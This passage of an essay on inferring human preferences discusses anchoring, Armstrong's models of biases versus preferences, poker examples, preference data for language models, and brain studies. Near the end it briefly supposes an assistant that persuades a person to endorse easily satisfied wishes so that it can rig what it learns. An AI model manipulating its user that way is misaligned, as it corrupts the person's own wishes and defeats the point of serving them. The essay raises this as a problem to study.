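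A woman is shopping online for one of four jackets, A, B, C and D. The site shows two jackets on its first page and two on its second. She looks at the second page only if nothing on the first is in stock, and picks the available jacket she likes best from the page she is on. With A and B on the first page, her choices as stock varies show that she prefers A to B and C to D. With A and D on the first page, they show that she prefers A to D and C to B. A and C are therefore her two favourites, and the adviser should put them on the first page. These two frames are enough to identify the best page, although they don't show whether she prefers A or C.

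Now suppose she looks through the jackets one by one and takes the first that is good enough. A and C are both good enough, and she likes C better, but she takes whichever of the two the site lists first. To help her, the adviser has to know which one she prefers, but even if he tries every order, he will learn only that both are good enough. Benkert and Netzer find the same problem with people who always accept the default when they choose between two options.

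Both shoppers sometimes miss the best jacket because of where the site put it, so they look much alike from outside. The adviser needs to know which procedure a shopper follows, and Benkert and Netzer expect him to learn this from evidence other than her choices, such as her eye movements or browsing. Even when the frames can eventually reveal the best frame, he may need a great many of them. In the worst case, the number grows with the number of possible rankings, which is 24 for four jackets and more than 3.6 million for ten.

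### What random assignment adds

Several of these methods rely on assigning people to situations at random. This solves a problem that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) describe in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, which concerns the data developers use to train language models. Typically, a user types a question, sees two answers and picks one. But the people who ask a given question aren't a random sample of users. Doctors, for example, ask more specialised medical questions and also like answers full of medical terms. A program that learns from their choices may predict that everyone wants medical terms in answers to such questions.

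If the experimenter instead assigns questions and answers at random, this difference between users can't distort the comparison. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar prove that, if every combination also has some chance of appearing, the share of people who pick an answer in the data equals the share who would pick it if everyone saw that pair.

Researchers tested how well programs predict choices in new situations by simulating two groups of raters, one judging how helpful answers were and the other how harmless. When each group saw only its own type of question, three programs learned to predict its choices well. On the other group's type of question, their accuracy fell to just below 55 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy improved when each group saw both types of question.

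Random assignment, however, identifies only what people choose. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also derive differences in reward, but only by assuming the usual formula for noisy choice. If 73 per cent of people pick the longer of two answers, the formula gives that answer one more unit of reward. It has no term for a bias towards length, so it counts any such bias as reward.

Suppose an experimenter takes many pairs of answers with the same content, makes one of each pair longer at random, and finds that people pick the longer one 73 per cent of the time. She can be confident that length caused the choices, but she cannot tell whether people enjoy the extra detail or mistake length for quality and waste their time reading. Repeating the experiment with a million people would make the 73 per cent figure more precise, but it would not answer that question.

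Anchoring experiments that use random numbers have the same limit, since they measure only the combined effect of the reward and the planner. To separate the two, an experimenter might also randomly warn some people that the number is meaningless. If the warning makes the prices people give follow the number less closely, it may have corrected a mistake, but it may also have embarrassed them into giving up a harmless pleasure in following the number, or led them to guess what the experimenter hoped to see.

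## Can brain structure or people's own judgements settle it?

An observer might be able to tell whether warning the shopper about the number corrected a mistake or spoiled something she enjoyed, either by seeing how her brain arrives at a price or by asking her. Armstrong has proposed using both kinds of evidence, though he accepts that neither removes the need for a normative assumption.

### Where the number enters

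Computer scientists often treat two programs as the same if they give the same output for every input. Armstrong sets this principle aside because such programs can still work in different ways, and he thinks we can use the difference to learn what an agent wants.

He imagines that the shopper values chocolates by averaging three numbers, each produced by a different part of her mind. The need module's number depends on how much she needs the chocolates, the emotion module's on how she feels when she sees them, and the similarity module's on how they compare with similar things. Suppose each module gives $20 when she has heard no number. If hearing 80 raises one of these numbers to $65, the average, and so the price she names, becomes (20 + 20 + 65) ÷ 3 = $35, whichever module changed.

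Armstrong draws four diagrams of such an agent. In two of them, the random number enters through the need module or the similarity module. It has no bearing on how much she needs chocolates or how good other chocolates are, so he counts its effect there as an error. In another diagram, the number enters through the emotion module. Feelings do respond to recent events, and a scream, for example, could easily affect hers. If people enjoy naming prices close to a number they have just heard, we should expect the number to enter there, so Armstrong takes this diagram as weak evidence that the anchoring isn't a bias. He regards the remaining diagram as neutral.

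Even the weak conclusion about emotion may be too strong. In this model, the emotion module registers how she feels about the chocolates. If hearing 80 makes them look delightful for a minute, she briefly likes the chocolates for no good reason, which is different from liking to stay near 80. She may regret paying $35 once the feeling has passed.

### Which facts she passes on

Armstrong applies a similar idea to the viewer who offers £1 or £3 for a bar of chocolate, depending on a wheel in one film scene and on nuts in the other. He supposes that her mind has two parts, a *modeller* and an *assessor*, and that both receive the film. The modeller picks out the relevant facts and sends them to the assessor, which returns a price. The modeller then reports that price.

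After the scene with the wheel, the modeller sends the assessor only the question of what a bar of chocolate is worth. The assessor's price still depends on the wheel, because the assessor also received the film. After the scene with the nuts, the modeller sends the same question along with whether the bar contains nuts.

Armstrong then adds the normative assumption that facts the modeller doesn't pass on are irrelevant to the viewer's reward function. Information about the wheel changes her offer without going through the modeller, so the wheel's effect is a bias. The modeller does pass on information about the nuts, so their effect is probably a preference.

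One can also build an agent that makes the same four offers but passes on different facts:

| Agent | Sent after the wheel scene | Sent after the nut scene | Effect of the wheel | Effect of the nuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | Question only | Question and nuts | Bias | Probably a preference |
| Altered | Question and amount on the wheel | Question only | Probably a preference | Bias |

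Armstrong accepts the reversed verdicts for the altered agent. He just wouldn't call it human.

The assumption could fail in either direction when applied to real people. Someone may love a chocolate for a trace of orange that she has never consciously noticed. Her modeller wouldn't pass on that information, so the assumption would treat her taste as a bias. Conversely, some of Chapman and Johnson's participants thought their social security numbers were informative. Their modellers would presumably pass on the digits, so the assumption would treat a false belief as a probable preference.

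### One call, two motives

Armstrong invented the modules, and the alternative he argues against, a liking for random numbers, is hard to take seriously. *Poker example* presents a case by Xavier O'Rourke in which both explanations are ordinary. Alice and Bob are the last two players in a hand of poker. Alice has four tens and can lose only if Bob holds the one pair of cards that gives him a straight flush. Bob has been playing very confidently and has just raised. Alice can call, which means matching his bet and comparing cards, or fold and let him have the pot.

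She may think Bob is very unlikely to hold those two cards, or she may infer from his confidence that he has them. She may want the money, or she may want to take Bob home, and think he will be more receptive if he wins.

| | She expects to have the better hand | She expects Bob to have the better hand |
|---|---|---|
| She wants the money | Call | Fold |
| She wants Bob to win | Fold | Call |

If she calls, she may be trying to win with a hand she trusts or trying to lose with one she doesn't.

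In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, Armstrong writes out a short program that could be making her decision. It computes a score,

a × h₁ + (1 − a) × h₂

where h₁ is her chance of winning if Bob's cards are random, h₂ is an estimate based on how Bob is behaving, and a is the weight she gives to the first of these. Suppose h₁ is 0.99 and h₂ is 0.2. If a is 0.9, the score is 0.891 + 0.02 = 0.911. If a is 0.1, the score is 0.099 + 0.18 = 0.279.

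One version of the program calls when the score is above 0.5, and another calls when it is below. The first calls if a is 0.9, and the second if a is 0.1. We can tell them apart by reading the program, but not by watching this hand. Alice wants to win if she calls on high scores and to lose if she calls on low ones.

### What the labels mean

This reading of the program depends on the score being Alice's chance of winning. There is little doubt about h₁, which rises as her cards get better. But h₂ depends only on how Bob behaves. Suppose Alice thinks Bob looks confident when he is bluffing. A low h₂ could then mean that she expects him to have a poor hand, so folding on a low score would mean giving up a hand she expected to win.

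The labels on the shopper's modules raise the same difficulty. Armstrong agrees that swapping the words "emotion" and "similarity" on his diagrams shouldn't change what we conclude about her. He wants to label each module by what it does at other times. A similarity module, for example, should retrieve memories of similar objects whenever she judges anything. Similarly, we would have more reason to call h₂ an estimate of Alice's chances if it rose when she had better cards, or if she corrected it in the right direction after seeing what Bob had been holding.

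Sometimes even learning doesn't help. In the word game Codenames, one player gives a clue and a teammate guesses which word it refers to. Bob's clue is "Aquatic", and the remaining words are "Dolphin", "New York", "Comet" and "Lice". Alice picks the word she thinks Bob associates most closely with the clue, which is New York, because it is on the coast. Her idea of Bob's associations also gets worse with every round. An observer could say that she understands Bob perfectly and is losing on purpose. Armstrong thinks we can reject this if her faulty idea belongs to a larger set of processes that she uses whenever she sees Bob or thinks about him. She would then be trying to understand him and failing. This seems reasonable, but it is a judgement about which explanation fits best, and someone determined could still defend the other one.

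Armstrong suggests that brain scans might supply the labels for people, because scans partly show how the brain handles particular ideas and images. But activity in one area is often hard to interpret. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* repeats the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack's warning about inferring a mental process from an active brain region. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, becomes active when people judge what something is worth to them, but also when they think about themselves, make moral judgements or plan ahead.

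### Two replies to the whole approach

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still holds for an observer who can see inside a person. An observer who knew every connection in the shopper's brain could still call the whole of it a planner and set her reward to zero, or say that the output of the emotion module is all she wants and that everything else is planning. Armstrong acknowledges this, but he hopes to assume less. The rule "Noise that enters through need or similarity is a bias" is much shorter than a list of everything a person wants, and it might cover many biases at once. But he admits that it is unsatisfying to adopt such a rule mainly because it gives the right answer about anchoring. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, he calls this line of work very preliminary and hopes that something better will soon replace it.

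Another reader argued that we don't need to look inside the agents, because agents like those in the four diagrams would always behave differently from one another if we varied their inputs enough. For instance, if the number enters through the similarity module, hearing 80 should also raise the shopper's guess about the price of other chocolates. If it enters through the emotion module, it should change how much she says she is looking forward to eating these. Armstrong replied that this works because his diagrams are so clean, and that a few extra connections between the modules would make it much harder. He accepted that a superhuman AI able to analyse every possible situation might learn as much from behaviour as from the brain.

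The poker players illustrate both sides of this dispute. Watching Alice for the rest of the evening may not show whether she mainly wants money or Bob. She may go home with Bob as a consolation prize even if she mainly wants money, or, if she mainly wants him, she may have played hard earlier so that he would enjoy beating a worthy opponent. Giving her more options, such as raising, would make her motives easier to infer, but a realistic Alice would also have more possible beliefs and motives. Armstrong later conceded, in *Figuring out what Alice wants*, that the uncertainty doesn't really last once we look beyond this narrow situation.

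The critics are probably right that enough tests could often locate the module. But they would still have to decide which modules count as part of what the shopper wants, and further tests of her behaviour can't settle that.

### Anchors in the brain

Few neuroscientists have studied anchored prices. Ma, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Anchors as Semantic Primes in Value Construction*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of students at Zhejiang University who were pricing unpleasant noises, much as Ariely's participants did, and analysed data from 19 of them. In each of 90 rounds, participants drew a random number by stopping a spinning shape on a screen, then listened to four seconds of noise. They said whether the number matched the payment they would want for hearing the noise again at four times the volume, then named the least they would accept. The experimenters had set the ranges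 so that high numbers were well above each participant's usual price and low numbers well below it.

On average, people asked for 14.2 yuan after high numbers and 10.6 after low ones. Within about half a second of seeing a high number, they also showed stronger brain signals of two kinds that earlier studies had linked to expecting something unpleasant. When the noise began, they showed a larger increase in theta waves, a slow brain rhythm that some studies link to negative emotion. The brain's basic response to the sound did not differ significantly. Ma and colleagues conclude that high numbers made people expect a worse noise and then made the noise feel worse. They argue that these differences would not have appeared if people had merely started from the number and adjusted towards their own price.

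If the noise really did feel worse after a high number, someone who asked for more money to bear it was reporting her experience accurately, and it would be harder to call her price a simple error. However, she was pricing a louder noise that she would hear only after all 90 rounds, when the earlier number might no longer affect her. She could have judged the sample correctly and still misjudged how much she would mind the repeat.

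The study also inferred feelings from brain signals that have other causes. Ma and colleagues note that earlier research attributed the same early signals to attention, and a high number may draw more attention than a low one. The difference in theta waves barely reached statistical significance, and the sample was small.

A better-known experiment with wine suggests that expectations can affect experience. *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness* reports that people enjoyed a wine more when they believed it was more expensive, and showed more activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, which many researchers think encodes pleasantness. Unlike a spinning shape, though, a price is normally some evidence of quality.

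Li, Yin and colleagues (2017), in *Controlling the Anchoring Effect through Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation*, tried to change brain activity instead of just recording it. They applied a weak current to the scalps of 90 students, aiming at the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area that helps people select relevant information and ignore the rest. For 15 minutes, one group received a current meant to reduce activity there and another received one meant to increase it. A third group received a sham treatment that stopped after 30 seconds. The students then priced chocolates, a bottle of wine and a novel after considering the last two digits of their phone numbers.

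This table shows the correlations between the digits and the prices, for the 88 students whose data they analysed:

| Treatment | Chocolates | Wine | Novel | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sham | 0.36 | −0.13 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Meant to reduce activity | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Meant to increase activity | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

They conclude that reducing activity strengthened anchoring and increasing it weakened anchoring. The figures support the first claim better than the second. In the sham group, average prices hardly rose with the phone-number digits, so there was little anchoring for increased activity to weaken. They also found that the groups named different prices on average, but this alone doesn't show a difference in anchoring, because people can name higher prices without following their phone numbers more closely.

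This result has at least two interpretations. The natural one is that people need this area to keep an irrelevant number out of their judgement, which makes anchoring look like a failure. The result then resembles the finding that people adjust less from an anchor when they are busy memorising something. But staying near the number may instead be a temptation, something people like to do and the area normally restrains. To choose between them, we would have to know already whether the restraint serves what people want.

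### Valuing and answering

Neither experiment cleanly separates a change in what people value from a change in how they answer. Researchers have separated the two for a different effect, people's reluctance to trade what they have. In *The art of the deal* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023), 64 people decided whether to buy lottery tickets at various prices and, in a separate block, whether to sell them.

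The researchers used a *drift diffusion model*, which treats a decision as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence. The evidence starts between two boundaries, one for each answer, and the person responds when it reaches either one. If a seller values tickets highly, her evidence moves faster towards the boundary for keeping the ticket. If she is instead reluctant to change anything, her evidence starts closer to that boundary. Both make her more likely to keep the ticket, but they affect her response times differently, so the researchers could estimate each effect from choices and response times together.

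They found both effects. Sellers gave tickets about 24 per cent more weight than buyers did. On a scale where 0 means choosing the money and 1 means choosing the ticket, buyers started at 0.47 and sellers at 0.52. The model fitted the data better with both effects than with only one.

None of these studies has used the same method with brain recordings and random numbers. The closest result is from *Valuations of target items are drawn towards unavailable decoy items*, in which people looked at a set of products for four seconds before learning which one they had to price. They offered more for the same product when the others in the set were more valuable, even though they could no longer get the others. The best explanation was a shift in the point from which evidence started to build up, and the study found no conclusive effect on how fast it built up. If random numbers work the same way,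 they change people's answers more than their valuations.

Other work suggests that anchors act in more than one way. In *Perceptual anchoring effects*, Garcia‐Marques and Fernandes (2023) asked people whether the proportion of a picture with a certain feature was above or below a number from 20 to 80 per cent, then asked them to estimate the proportion. The numbers shifted people's answers and affected how well they could tell one proportion from another. Some psychologists have proposed instead that an anchor distorts the scale, so that $35 sounds modest to someone who has just heard 80. *Anchoring without scale distortion* casts doubt on this, because anchors still influenced estimates after people had answered twelve other questions that used different values on the same scale.

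Brain scans might not help much in telling bias from preference either. *How prior preferences determine decision-making frames and biases in the human brain* found traces of a starting-point bias in activity recorded two seconds before the options appeared. The traces were in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and other areas that neuroscientists associate with valuation. So a random number's effect could show up in these areas and still be a bias in how people respond.

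This distinction also may not separate what people want from their mistakes. A seller who gives her ticket more weight may have grown fond of it, or she may be misjudging what it is worth, though Sheng and colleagues call both effects biases, including the one on valuation. Some of the reluctance to change that appears in her starting point may likewise be a reasonable wish to avoid trouble. Even if we measured both quantities perfectly, we would know how she decides but would still have to ask which of them she would stand by.

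### What she would disown

Armstrong thinks that people's models of themselves offer a more principled way to identify biases. Suppose the shopper expects, before she goes out, to offer whatever the chocolates are worth to her, and predicts that she will name $20. She then hears the number 80 and names $35. Her prediction was wrong, but Armstrong suggests that she may still have been right about what she values. On this proposal, her reward function is the one she thinks she has, and the number's influence is a bias because it isn't part of her model of herself.

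This has an advantage over the rule about modules, because it relies on her own view of which influences matter. But people also leave out influences they have never noticed. A man may believe that he chooses wine only for its taste, when he also enjoys a handsome label. If a friend pointed this out, he might cheerfully agree. His picture of himself was incomplete, and treating his pleasure in the label as a bias would be a mistake.

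A better test is whether people disown an influence once they know about it. The artificial agent that blocks its view of the number whenever it foresees the effect comes closer to this standard than one that leaves the number out of its self-model. Many shoppers would probably disown the number's influence too, if someone explained where the number came from and how it had affected their offer.

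People's views of themselves can change, however. One of Armstrong's readers imagined a philosopher who uses heroin and keeps changing her mind about whether it gives her what she really wants. The drug feels the same each time, but introspection, philosophical arguments and scans of her own brain change her opinion, and she can never be sure that she has finished revising it. The reader considered using the view she would settle on after thinking for a very long time, but saw that she might never settle, or that there might be no fact about which of her drives are biases. Armstrong agreed that changing opinions were one of the main problems for his approach.

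He connected this with the problem of learning processes that can be rigged or influenced. If an assistant serves whatever wishes she endorses, it could gain by persuading her to endorse ones that are easy to satisfy, like the assistant that makes a person want to hum. A rule that counts only considered opinions would need another rule about which ways of changing someone's mind are fair.

The poker example raises two more doubts about asking people to explain their behaviour. Alice has good reasons to lie, because admitting that she wants Bob could ruin her chances with him, and explaining how she reads his behaviour could cost her money. She may also not know what she wants. One reader suggested that someone who wants two things almost equally may decide afterwards that she wanted the one she got. If Alice went home with Bob, she would then sincerely report that she had been after him all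 along.

### How far people agree

An observer who distrusts a person's account of herself could ask other people. In *Three anchorings*, Armstrong is hopeful because people often agree about who is being irrational, as he thinks they do about the social security digits, though he doesn't claim that they always agree. He infers that people use similar internal models of one another, which an AI system might learn.

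He cites no experiment, and the evidence elsewhere is mixed. The people who judged one walker's preferences in Evans and colleagues' street map were almost evenly split.

People from different cultures can also explain the same conduct differently. In a 1984 study, the psychologist Joan Miller asked Americans in Chicago and Hindus in Mysore, India, to explain good and bad things that people they knew had done. American adults more often mentioned a person's character, while Indian adults more often mentioned duties, relationships and circumstances. In one case, a lawyer had a motorcycle accident, left his injured passenger at a hospital and went on to court. Americans tended to call him irresponsible, while Indians tended to mention his duty to be in court. Young children in the two countries differed much less than adults did, which suggests that people learn some of these habits of explanation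 as they grow up.

Miller's results weaken Armstrong's inference from agreement to a shared human model. An observer who learns from judges in one city may learn local assumptions about how far conduct reveals what someone wants. But the results don't show that Indians and Americans would disagree about a random number. Miller studied how people explain behaviour, which is related to judging whether it was a mistake but isn't the same thing.

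People disagree about the rules of rational choice. Leonard Savage once changed his mind about some gambles to fit his own theory. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave students similar choices and had them read one argument for Savage's principle and one against it. Many students broke the principle and kept breaking it after reading the argument in its favour. In the experiments that Caltech describes, some people instead asked to change their choices.

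Agreement is therefore most useful when nobody can think of a good reason for the influence, as with a number from a wheel. An adviser can rely on it there if he assumes that people's shared judgement is a good guide to what a person wants. Agreement is less useful for Savage's gambles, because an adviser who sided with the majority would have to tell the minority that they were mistaken about their own preferences, even though they had considered the arguments on both sides.
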